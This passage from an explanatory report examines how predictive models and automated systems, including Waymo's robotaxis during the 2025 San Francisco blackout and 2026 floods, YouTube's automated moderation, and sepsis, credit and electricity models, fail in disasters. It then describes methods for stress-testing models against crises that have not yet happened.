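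KQED reports that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one operator for every 43 cars. The number working on the evening of the blackout is unknown. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the supervisors that the company can increase remote assistance to match demand, but on 20 December it did not do so fast enough.

### Was it a management failure?

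Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

Much of the later evidence supports him. Waymo acknowledges the backlog, and it had several hours of warning. Signals were dark from noon, and Waymo's own facilities had lost power by about 3 pm. The company did not set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals until after the blackout.

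There had also been a near miss on 8 June 2025, when San Francisco had activated its emergency operations centre. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem after the mayor sent a text, which he had to do again six months later.

Suspending service earlier might have helped less than Koopman implies. Waymo reports no notable problems before about 5 pm, so under his rule it would have suspended service less than an hour earlier. The ambulance set out at 5:14, and the streets would hardly have been clear by then. Stopping at 3 pm, when the company was already recalling cars, would have left fewer on the road for the surge, but it would also have removed a means of transport when people needed one. One resident told Fortune that he was calling an Uber to the airport because the blackout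 had closed his train station.

Koopman's distinction between the cars and their management is also too sharp. The length of the queue depends on the number of staff and on how often the software sends a request, which is an engineering decision. In the example above, going from four operators to eight has the same effect on the balance between requests and staff as halving the share of crossings with a request. Waymo had kept a cautious setting from its early days while its fleet grew, and both engineers and managers could have noticed that the setting no longer suited the size of the fleet.

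Engineers also decide where a car waits. Smith says that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Waymo claims. Cars waiting at the kerb would have blocked fewer people, even if remote staff had answered them just as slowly.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been avoided if the cars had been free to proceed without the extra check. Whether removing the check would be safe depends on how often remote staff overrule the software at dark signals, which Waymo has not published. If they almost never do, the check adds delay and little safety, but if they sometimes stop a car from pulling out in front of a bus, removing it would reduce traffic jams and cause crashes.

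### Repairs and new rules

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send to remote assistance. Jain told the supervisors that cars in a marked region do not need to contact it about dark traffic lights. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first, according to SFCTA.

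Marking a region addresses the cause of the backlog, because the cars no longer send hundreds of requests with the same answer. But it also removes the human check when junctions are most chaotic, with heavy traffic and police officers directing cars by hand. The approach works only if someone marks the right area soon enough.

At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but made few firm commitments. Its representatives would not give the number of extra staff for emergencies. They also would not promise to connect the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software, as the fire and emergency departments had asked.

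California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, made some of this compulsory in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

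| On 20 December 2025 | Rule since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a hotline call | Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds |
| A car blocked a unit near Grant Avenue after a message to avoid the area | Companies must direct cars to leave a restricted area within two minutes |

Even if an operator answers within the 30 seconds the rule requires, the car may not move. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them. A car in gridlock may also have no way out of a restricted area. The rule does address one of the failures of 20 December, because a company must now keep its hotline staffed during a surge like the one that overwhelmed Waymo's.

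The new rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report when their cars become immobilised. They allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. They do not change the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

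San Francisco had asked the Commission for more, including emergency plans that grow with fleet size and joint exercises with the city. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also told Insurance Journal that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue example supports tying requirements to fleet size, because a rate of requests per car that is harmless with 200 cars can cause a long backlog with 400.

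Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's Fourth of July fireworks and blocked it for hours. The crowds were large and traffic was heavy, but there was no blackout. Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He wanted companies to prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns. He has little power to require this because the state regulates driverless cars.

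On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. These cars had kept moving when they should have stopped, the opposite of what happened in the blackout. Making cars more decisive could therefore reduce the blackout problem but worsen the freeway one, though nothing links Waymo's blackout update to the freeway incidents.

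### The floods of November 2026

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo's cars got stuck even though the company had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of incidents involving commercial robots.

At about 10:20 am, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open. A passenger in another Waymo posted that he had been in the car for an hour and a half on a trip across the city. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach customer support. Another Waymo broke down or got stuck at Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo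 paused the service at about 11 am.

Human drivers had trouble too. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater a few minutes after the Oak Street video. Stopping at the water's edge may well have been safer for the Waymo's passengers than driving on, but it was a bad place to stop.

The fix that followed the blackout would not have helped much with flooding. The standard rule for a dark signal is to treat it as a four-way stop, so Waymo can send that instruction to every car in a region. No single instruction works for flooded streets, because one may be two inches deep and the next two feet. Each car needs its own decision, and a remote operator looking at muddy water on a screen may not be able to tell the depth either.

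A smaller fleet makes fewer requests, but a flood can increase the requests per car enough to outweigh that reduction. The passenger's car pulled over about once every nine minutes. It is not known whether each stop needed an operator, but if so, 40 cars stopping that often would have been enough to overload the four operators in the queue example, which had 400 cars. Waymo has not published how many cars were on the road on 18 November, how often they stopped or how long they waited for help.

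The 30-second rule also doesn't address the passenger's trouble reaching support, because it protects first responders but not riders. In its January filing, Waymo had opposed any required response time for customer support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars handle more on their own.

Waymo paused all Bay Area service before the next storm. The pause began at 4 am on Monday 23 November, and the company cited forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and official advice to avoid unnecessary travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) notes that the company set no end date.

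A full pause is the most reliable way to keep robotaxis from blocking flooded streets, but it leaves riders to find other transport in a holiday week. It also requires advance warning, and Waymo announced this pause on the Sunday, which left time to clear the cars from the streets overnight. After the blackout, Koopman worried about an earthquake, which would strike while the cars were already on the road.

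## When a model makes the disaster worse: the cases compared

A wrong prediction can cost money or waste people's time without making a disaster worse. Of the five cases, only the San Francisco blackout includes a documented delay to emergency responders. The table compares the cases using the questions in the case record.

| Case | What shifted | How fast the error showed | What held | Who bore the cost | Recovery |
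|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery availability | Shelves emptied and orders moved to scarce goods | Usually the same day | Shoppers' reports of missing items | Customers, shoppers and Instacart | Three-quarters of the drop regained in three months |
| Electricity demand | Demand fell for the same weekday and weather | About a day | Experts' corrections | Power producers and grid operators | Unrepaired model still inaccurate after 12 weeks |
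| Credit | Relief raised scores and prevented defaults | Months to years | Manual overrides, in part | Lenders and investors | Some effects lasted into 2025 |
| Sepsis alerts | More patients looked septic | A few weeks | A committee with the power to pause alerts | Nurses, with the effect on patients unknown | Alerts resumed after a pause of unpublished length |
| Robotaxis | Dark signals became common | Five hours after the first signals failed | Suspending the service | Emergency crews, dispatchers and other road users | Service back the next day, repairs within six weeks |

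Some errors caused harm even though people noticed them quickly. Waymo suspended its service within an hour of the surge in requests, but by then a stopped car had blocked an ambulance. EDF's experts could correct a demand forecast before anyone used it to schedule a power station. But a robotaxi carries out a decision to wait automatically, so people can respond only after the car has stopped.

Recovery times are hard to compare because a service can resume before anyone repairs the model. Waymo resumed carrying passengers on 21 December, except in areas still without power, but told regulators about its repairs only at the end of January. A second shock can also come before a model has recovered from the first. Vanian reports that in early June 2020, while Instacart was still retraining its model, nationwide protests over the killing of George Floyd changed shopping patterns and closed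 some stores.

Companies bear some of the cost of their own errors. Instacart found that customers who received everything they ordered were twice as likely to order again as those whose orders were missing many items. The difference was larger for new customers, and the pandemic brought many of them.

### Costly errors and errors that feed back

The French electricity forecasts were wrong and expensive, but they did not make the pandemic worse. Obst and colleagues warn that a threat to the grid could have had more serious consequences than usual then, but they report no power cut. It probably helped that the forecasts overestimated demand, which meant planning for too much power rather than too little.

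Credit models could make a recession worse. Liberty Street Economics describes a cycle after 2007 in which foreclosures contributed to the financial crisis and the crisis then caused more foreclosures, though models played no part in it. A loan-loss model that predicts too many defaults could start a similar cycle if banks respond by lending less. Borrowers with low credit scores found it harder to get credit in 2020, but no published evidence connects this to the models' errors, and pandemic relief kept defaults low.

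Sepsis alerts could have harmed other patients by taking nurses away from their care, but nobody has measured whether those patients received worse care. At Instacart, a wrong score could keep a customer from choosing a replacement, but it did not cause the item to run out.

In San Francisco, the cars' errors did affect the emergency response. SFMTA documents a delayed ambulance and obstructed fire crews, but no injury.

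### Four conditions for a failure multiplier

A model's errors are more likely to add harm to a disaster under four conditions:

- Many copies of the model respond to the disaster in the same way.
- The errors take up the time of people whom the emergency also needs.
- The model's outputs change the situation it then has to handle.
- The disaster weakens a safeguard at the same time as it makes the model less reliable.

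| Case | Copies respond alike | Errors use scarce people | Outputs change the situation | Disaster weakens a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery availability | Yes | Partly | Only the data | Partly |
| Electricity demand | No | No | No evidence | No |
| Credit | Yes | No evidence | Only the data | Yes |
| Sepsis alerts | Yes | Yes | No evidence | Partly |
| Robotaxis | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

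Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area. Cars with the same software are more likely to hesitate together at a dark traffic light than human drivers, some of whom hesitate while others go.

This can cause trouble even without a disaster. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo's cars at the Fourth of July celebrations, when the power was on. By contrast, the French researchers combined electricity forecasts that differed enough for their errors to partly cancel out.

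A model's errors can make a disaster worse by taking up the time of scarce emergency workers. During a blackout, firefighters have to free people from lifts and answer alarms set off by the loss of power, and a stalled robotaxi adds to their work. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release it to the firefighters to move.

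City officials and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on first responders to move disabled cars, according to SFCTA. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. Training probably makes each removal quicker, but Waymo still depends on the people who are busiest in a disaster.

A model's outputs can change the situation it is responding to. Waymo's waiting cars added to congestion, which may have caused more of them to stop. The company has not published how many of its cars stopped because of another Waymo.

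In the grocery and credit cases, the models' outputs changed the data but not the disaster. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives an example from policing of outputs changing the data. A model predicts more crime in one area, so police patrol it more and find more crime, which appears to confirm the prediction. Similarly, the items Instacart hid and the applicants lenders refused produced no outcomes that could have corrected the models.

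**Safeguards that fail with the model.** Axios reports that the San Francisco blackout also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames its slow replies on the number of requests, not on lost connections, but a car that cannot reach remote staff has to wait even if they are available. In the credit case, relief kept missed payments from affecting the scores and from appearing in some of the records that developers used to check them. In the French electricity case, by contrast, the meters still functioned and EDF's experts were still working.

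The robotaxi case is the only one that probably meets all four conditions. This is weak evidence for the conditions, because they describe features of cases whose outcomes were already known. A fairer test would be to apply them to new disasters and check whether the systems that meet them are the ones that add harm.

### How a shared cause defeats two safeguards

A simple calculation shows how much a common-cause failure matters. Suppose a company has two safeguards against a model's errors, such as an alarm and a human reviewer, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

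0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables both. The shared cause strikes 0.1% of the time, and each safeguard fails for reasons of its own another 0.9% of the time:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 11 in 10,000

Each safeguard is as reliable as before, but they fail together about 11 times as often. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps:

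| Number of safeguards | Total failures in 10,000 trials, if independent | Total failures in 10,000 trials, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 1 | 10.8 |
| Three | 0.01 | 10.0 |

If the third safeguard also fails 1% of the time but is unaffected by the shared cause, all three fail together about once in 100,000 times. If a company already has two reviewers in one office, a third reviewer there would add little protection against a lockdown, while one who can work from home would add much more.

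Tests in normal conditions would miss most joint failures. In the two-safeguard example, 10 of the 10.8 joint failures happen when the shared cause occurs. A company that ran only such tests would find fewer than one joint failure in 10,000 trials and might conclude that its safeguards were independent.

A real disaster may weaken safeguards without disabling them. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests modelling links between safeguards with copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions into a single one. A copula could represent an alarm that gets slower as reviewers get busier. Data to fit it are hard to find, because companies rarely observe both safeguards in a disaster.

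### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube lost a safeguard in March 2020, when it sent many of its human reviewers home. They could not review content from home for privacy and legal reasons, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020).

YouTube says its reviewers normally clear millions of videos each quarter that its software has flagged. When it didn't have enough reviewers, YouTube let the software remove more videos on its own rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check. Software first detected 95% of the videos that YouTube removed in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

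The table's figures come from YouTube's quarterly enforcement reports. Tubefilter (2020) reported the removals, and TheWrap reported the appeals and second-quarter reinstatements. The number of first-quarter reinstatements comes from YouTube's statement that 25% of appeals succeeded.

| Measure | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
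| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

Creators appealed against about the same share of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. Confirmed mistakes therefore doubled as a share of removals and almost quadrupled in number. TheWrap gives a lower figure of 5.6 million for first-quarter removals, which would hardly change these rates.

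The true number of mistakes was probably higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for most videos it removed without human review.

The quarters also overlap slightly because creators have 30 days to appeal, so some second-quarter appeals concern videos that YouTube removed in the first, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. More videos may also have broken the rules. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation* reports that YouTube attributed part of the rise in removals to people making more videos at home, but would not say how many more.

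YouTube deliberately removed too much, especially for violent extremism and child safety. Its removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Facebook also sent moderators home, but International Business Times reports that its enforcement fell. A company that loses reviewers has to accept more errors, but it can influence whether those are wrongful removals or harmful posts that stay online.

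YouTube was bringing more reviewers back by September 2020, about six months after it sent them home. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that the software was less precise than people.

It is unclear whether YouTube's software made the pandemic worse. *The State of AI Ethics Report* says platforms took down legitimate information about COVID-19 and that getting it restored was laborious. Nobody has published figures on how many people missed useful health advice as a result. Leaving more videos online could also have done harm, because some would have contained false medical claims.

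### When many organisations rely on one model

When many sites share a model, it can fail at all of them at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different sepsis model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of failing in a pandemic. On average, five models fail, and the chance that 20 or more fail is less than one in a million. If all 100 hospitals use the same model and it fails either everywhere or nowhere, the average number of hospitals affected is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 are affected at once.

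The difference matters most where organisations depend on one another. A hospital with a failing model can ask a neighbouring hospital for advice or send it patients, but that helps less if the neighbour is dealing with the same surge in alerts.

Real cases fall between these extremes. In the 24-hospital study, the hospitals used the same Epic model on different patients. Alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals, while results at the smaller ones were mixed. Bank of England researchers had a similar worry about banks that buy models from the same supplier, but their survey did not measure how often those banks made the same mistakes.

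Organisations can also rely on the same data. Many lenders that replaced their own models with simple decision trees in 2020 still used credit bureau scores, so relief affected all of them. When Google stopped updating its mobility reports in 2022, every forecaster who used them stopped getting new data at the same time.

Manheim describes a way for separate systems to cause harm together, which the paper calls accidental steering. Each system has an effect too small to matter alone, but together they push a situation past a threshold. If αᵢ is the effect of system i and a is the threshold, the condition is:

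each αᵢ < a, but α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ > a

Suppose 20 banks each provide 5% of a region's loans, and businesses start to fail if total lending drops by more than 10%. One bank that cuts its lending by 20% reduces the total by only 1%. If all 20 make the same cut because their models predict many defaults, total lending falls by 20%. Businesses then fail and default because of the cuts, so the prediction appears to have been right.

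The systems in this hypothetical example need not be identical. Banks with different models could make the same cut if all the models use unemployment as an input and were trained on data from the same past recessions. Buying models from several suppliers therefore reduces the risk less than it appears to.

Sharing a model also has advantages. Waymo could send one update to its whole fleet after the blackout, while 100 hospitals that each used a different model would need 100 separate repairs. A large supplier may also notice a problem at one customer in time to warn the others.

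### The disaster without the model

Some evidence suggests that concern about failure multipliers is exaggerated. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao, 2025) found no widely publicised disaster that AI had caused, alone or in combination with other causes. Its examples of AI making a natural disaster worse are hypothetical. The San Francisco blackout doesn't contradict the paper's finding, because a substation fire caused the blackout and the robotaxis added to the disruption.

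Many of the errors were also brief. The worst of the robotaxi backlog lasted a few hours, and Michigan paused its alerts within a month. But a short failure can do serious harm if it comes when people most need help, as the delayed ambulance shows.

People made mistakes in the same kinds of situation. Arkema's staff badly underestimated the floodwater, and the winners of the electricity competition made their forecasts slightly worse by adjusting them by hand. Human drivers also got stuck in San Francisco's floods.

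The disaster with the model should therefore be compared with the same disaster without it. Without its availability model, Instacart would have relied more on stock updates up to a day old. EDF could have used demand from a recent similar day as its forecast, which might have done better than its unrepaired model after the first few days. Without sepsis alerts, doctors would have relied on their own observations, as they did in Michigan during the pause. No published study measures the difference in harm for any of the five cases.

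Perrier proposes modelling a process twice, once with AI and once without, and comparing severe losses as well as the average. Suppose one task in 1,000 falls in a disaster, and staff take 10 minutes to complete a task on a normal day and 60 in a disaster, while a model takes 8 minutes on a normal day and 600 in a disaster.

| Measure | Staff | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, all tasks | 10.1 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
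| Average time, slowest 1% of tasks | 15 minutes | 67 minutes |

The model is faster than staff on average but takes ten times as long in a disaster. Someone who looks only at the average would choose the model. Whether it is still the better choice depends on how much harm a long delay does.

A fair comparison for robotaxis would also have to count any crashes they avoided, because their riders might otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who can misjudge a dark junction. Nobody has published a crash rate for human drivers at the city's dark junctions that day.

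SFMTA accepts that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. It considers preparing for larger fleets and larger emergencies more important than working out the exact share of the blame. The cause of the ambulance's delay is clearer than that of the general congestion because, according to city records, a disabled Waymo stopped the ambulance. Heavy traffic might have slowed it anyway, but the first fire crew reached Grant Avenue in four minutes that evening, so the car probably caused most of the 40-minute delay.

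## Testing a model against a crisis that has not happened

Researchers studied all five cases after the event, once alerts had overwhelmed the nurses and cars had stopped in the street. An organisation can look for similar weaknesses in advance with a stress test, which tries out a model and its safeguards under severe but plausible conditions. Testers take old records with known outcomes, change them as a disaster might, run the model on them and work out what people or machines would have done with the results.

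### Why measuring the shift is not enough

It would be cheaper to measure how far the inputs might move and assume that larger shifts do more damage. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested this assumption with two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on road traffic data. They sorted two sets of readings from lowest to highest and took the average gap between them as the size of the shift. In San Diego, the smallest shift did the most damage:

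| Change in the data | Size of shift (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55 | +29% | +8% |
| Most sensors to those in one held-out area | 93 | −26% | −26% |
| Peak to off-peak hours | 142 | −34% | −35% |

Both models rescale each stretch of recent data by its own average and spread before they forecast. If traffic halves at every hour, the rescaled data and the percentage error stay the same, although the measured shift is large. A change in the daily pattern can harm the forecasts more, even when the measured shift is smaller.

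The contrast is weaker than it appears in the table. Errors counted in vehicles are small on quiet roads because there is little traffic, but in percentage terms Chronos-2 was 63% worse off-peak. The result for the held-out area also depends on how the team divided up the sensors. When the team measured each model against a simple historical average, the size of a shift had no relation to the loss of accuracy across nine shifts in three datasets. These shifts were ordinary weekends and quiet hours, not disasters, but they show that testers have to run the model to find out how much a shift harms it.

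### From a hazard to an altered dataset

A heatwave and a hospital's sepsis model illustrate the steps:

1. List each input and what it depends on. A temperature reading depends on a nurse with time to take it. A blood result depends on the laboratory, its cooling and the network that delivers the result.
2. Choose hazards that could affect several inputs at once. A heatwave affects patients, staff and laboratory equipment.
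3. Trace how each hazard would change behaviour, recording rules and the supply of data. More patients arrive with heatstroke, which causes fever without infection. The hospital tells nurses to measure stable patients less often. Blood results arrive four hours late.
4. Alter copies of old records to match. Testers can add copies of past heatstroke patients, delete some readings and delay the blood results.
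5. Run the model with the settings it has in everyday use, including its alert threshold and its rule for filling in missing values.
6. Judge the decisions that follow as well as the error. Here that means counting the alerts each nurse would have to check and the septic patients who would wait longer for treatment.

Testers should be able to simulate changes in the world and faults in the data separately or together. Leest and colleagues reproduce both on old labelled records and combine them, because the same failed data transfer can be harmless with one group of users and damaging with another. Their method copies changes that engineers have already observed in live data, so testers have to invent the changes for a crisis that has not happened.

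It also helps to write down the expected result and the acceptable limit before the run. Bishi and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and two of the three they could check were wrong. They predicted that an add-on that adapts Chronos-2 to new data would reduce the weekend damage by at least 10%, but it raised the weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles.

### Replaying a past crisis

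The most realistic test data come from a real crisis. Obst and colleagues, for example, compared French electricity forecasts on data from the lockdown weeks. Replaying a crisis is a fair test only if the model gets no information that was unavailable on the day. Testers have to release each outcome on the date when people learned it, use official statistics as first published rather than as later revised, and fix the model's settings before they look at the crisis data.

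Leaking test conditions into the training data can make a model look far better than it is. In the San Diego data, a traffic model called Graph WaveNet had an average weekend error of 15.4 vehicles when its training data included weekends, and 29.3 when it was trained on the same amount of data from weekdays alone. Replaying a past crisis with crisis data in the training set could understate a model's error by just as much.

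In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models on supply-chain records from before the pandemic (before February 2020) and tested them on records from after July 2020. The models covered eight tasks, such as predicting payment terms. Each model produced a set of possible answers that was meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. The share of sets containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard measures detected a shift in the data in all eight tasks, but their readings had almost no relation to the size of the drop.

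Each model's reliance on its most important input was a better guide (a correlation of 0.83). The two models that drew more than half their predictive weight from one input lost 77 and 72 points. The guide was imperfect, since the model that lost only 0.1 points drew 43% of its weight from one input. It also worked much less well for random forests.

Lee's replay does not cover the first shock, because the prediction sets were calibrated on records from February to July 2020. The worst failures came from models that relied on transaction numbers, most of which are new in any later period, with or without a pandemic. Running the same split on an ordinary year would show how much the pandemic contributed to the failures.

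### Changing several inputs together

Disasters usually change several inputs at once. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) points out that Winter Storm Uri brought Texas record heating demand, frozen power stations and sensor outages together in February 2021. A tester who raises demand in one run and removes sensors in another does not test the model against that combination.

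Combined changes can also do more harm than the sum of the separate ones. If a model sends 30% more alerts, each nurse has 30% more to check. If 30% of nurses are off sick, the rest have 43% more. If both happen, each remaining nurse has 86% more (1.3 / 0.7 = 1.86), compared with the 73% found by adding the two increases.

Changing inputs independently can also produce impossible records, such as −15°C in Texas in July, and a model's error on these is of little use. Testers can instead copy whole days from the most extreme records, which keeps realistic combinations of inputs but limits the test to combinations that have already occurred. They can also model the links between inputs with copulas, as Perrier proposes for safeguards. This allows new combinations, but testers have to guess how strong the links would be in a disaster.

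### Removing or freezing inputs

Testers can delete an input to imitate a lost data feed, or freeze it at its last value to imitate a feed that has stopped updating. A frozen input is harder to notice than a missing one because it still looks valid.

The size of a fault does not reliably predict its effect. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns might matter little, while a short delay in another input could do serious damage. When Bishi and colleagues cut the traffic history given to their models from 128 hours to 48, the weekend error changed by about 3%. Cutting it to 24 hours raised TimesFM's weekend error from 23.8 to 33.2 vehicles and more than doubled both models' weekday errors, probably because a single day cannot show which patterns repeat daily.

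*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests models when the set of available inputs changes. It changes the availability of a single input, the most or least relevant inputs, or a random selection. Removing several at once is important because two inputs can carry the same information. A model may then lose little accuracy if one is missing but a great deal if both are.

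Like the tests of electricity forecasts with noisy temperatures, these cover failures of the data supply but leave people's behaviour unchanged.

### Changing the relation between inputs and outcomes

Testers imitate concept shift by keeping the inputs the same and changing the outcomes. They can look for the smallest change that would make a decision unacceptable, rather than guess the new relation between inputs and outcomes.

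The loan-loss rule from the credit example predicts a default rate of 1% plus 0.5 times the unemployment rate. At 10% unemployment, it predicts 6% defaults. If a bank has set aside enough money to cover 8% defaults, the multiplier can rise from 0.5 to 0.7 before the money runs out. Economists can then discuss whether 0.7 is plausible, which is easier than predicting the multiplier in the next recession.

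The test should include outcomes that are better than expected as well as worse. In the pandemic example, relief cut the multiplier to about 0.08, so 10% unemployment would bring only 1.8% defaults. A bank that prepared for 6% would have set aside too much money and might have refused loans that borrowers would have repaid.

### How often the relation changes in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that concept shift is very common in tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as loan files. Testing only for changes in the mix of cases could therefore miss a common problem. They trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another. In 169 pairs of training and test data, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Concept shift accounted for most of the loss in 80%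 of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, or in 87% according to its detailed results.

| Prediction task | Change | Drop in accuracy | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

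Almost all the evidence comes from comparisons between places, but a disaster is a change over time. In the table's only comparison between years, covariate shift accounted for most of the loss. That comparison covers seven years of slow change, so it is a weak guide to a sudden shock. The share of the loss attributed to each type of shift also depends on the method used to divide it, as the two-group example showed.

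Later work from overlapping teams extends the finding but does not fill this gap. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; expanded version revised 2025) tested 45 methods on 172 pairs from eight datasets. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and training methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* examined 7,650 shifts, all between places.

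How useful ordinary accuracy is for choosing a model also depends on the type of shift. When Liu, Wang and colleagues changed only the mix of ages in Californian data, models that were more accurate before the change were usually more accurate after it, and accuracy before the change explained 84% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. When the shift was from California to Puerto Rico, it explained only 19%. Everyday accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to which of a company's models would do best after a concept shift.

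### The worst share of the data

When testers don't know which cases a disaster would make more common, they can calculate a model's worst result on any sufficiently large group. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) find the highest average loss (any measure of how bad an error is) among all subgroups that make up at least a share α of the data.

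Suppose ten equally common kinds of case have average losses of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10, for an overall average of 4. With α = 20%, a subgroup must contain at least two kinds. The two kinds with the highest losses average 9, and adding a third lowers that average. The highest possible subgroup average is therefore the mean loss of the worst 20%.

| Smallest share allowed (α) | Losses averaged | Highest average loss |
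|---|---|---|
| 100% | All ten | 4.0 |
| 50% | 10, 8, 6, 4, 3 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 10, 8, 6 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 10, 8 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.0 |

The same reasoning works when the subgroup includes only part of one kind of case. With α = 25%, it contains the two worst kinds and half of the third worst, so the highest average is (10 + 8 + 3) / 2.5 = 8.4. In finance, this quantity is called expected shortfall, and Perrier recommends it for measuring rare but severe losses from AI.

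Testers can also set an acceptable loss and find the smallest subgroup size at which the model stays within it. If the limit is 8, the model passes for every subgroup with at least 30% of the data. A robust model would pass for much smaller subgroups.

In covariate shift, a disaster changes only the mix of cases, so each kind of case keeps its average loss. As long as no kind becomes more than 1/α times as common as before, the new mix matches a subgroup of the old data, so the calculation covers it. In the two-group example, group B grew from 10% of cases to 70%, a sevenfold rise, so α is one seventh. The worst seventh of the old data contains all of B and a small part of A, and its error rate is 14.6%, the same as the total error after the change of mix.

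The calculation uses the old loss for each kind of case, so it does not cover concept shift, which changes those losses. When group A's error rose from 2% to 15%, the total error reached 15.5% without any change in the mix of cases, exceeding the calculated worst case of 14.6%. The calculation also cannot cover kinds of case that never appeared in the old data.

Testers can choose subgroups by outcome as well as by inputs. The worst seventh of cases would then contain every error, so its error rate would be 3.8 / 14.3, or 27%. This method covers some concept shift because it lets errors become more common among cases with the same inputs, but it leaves out outcomes that never occurred in the old data.

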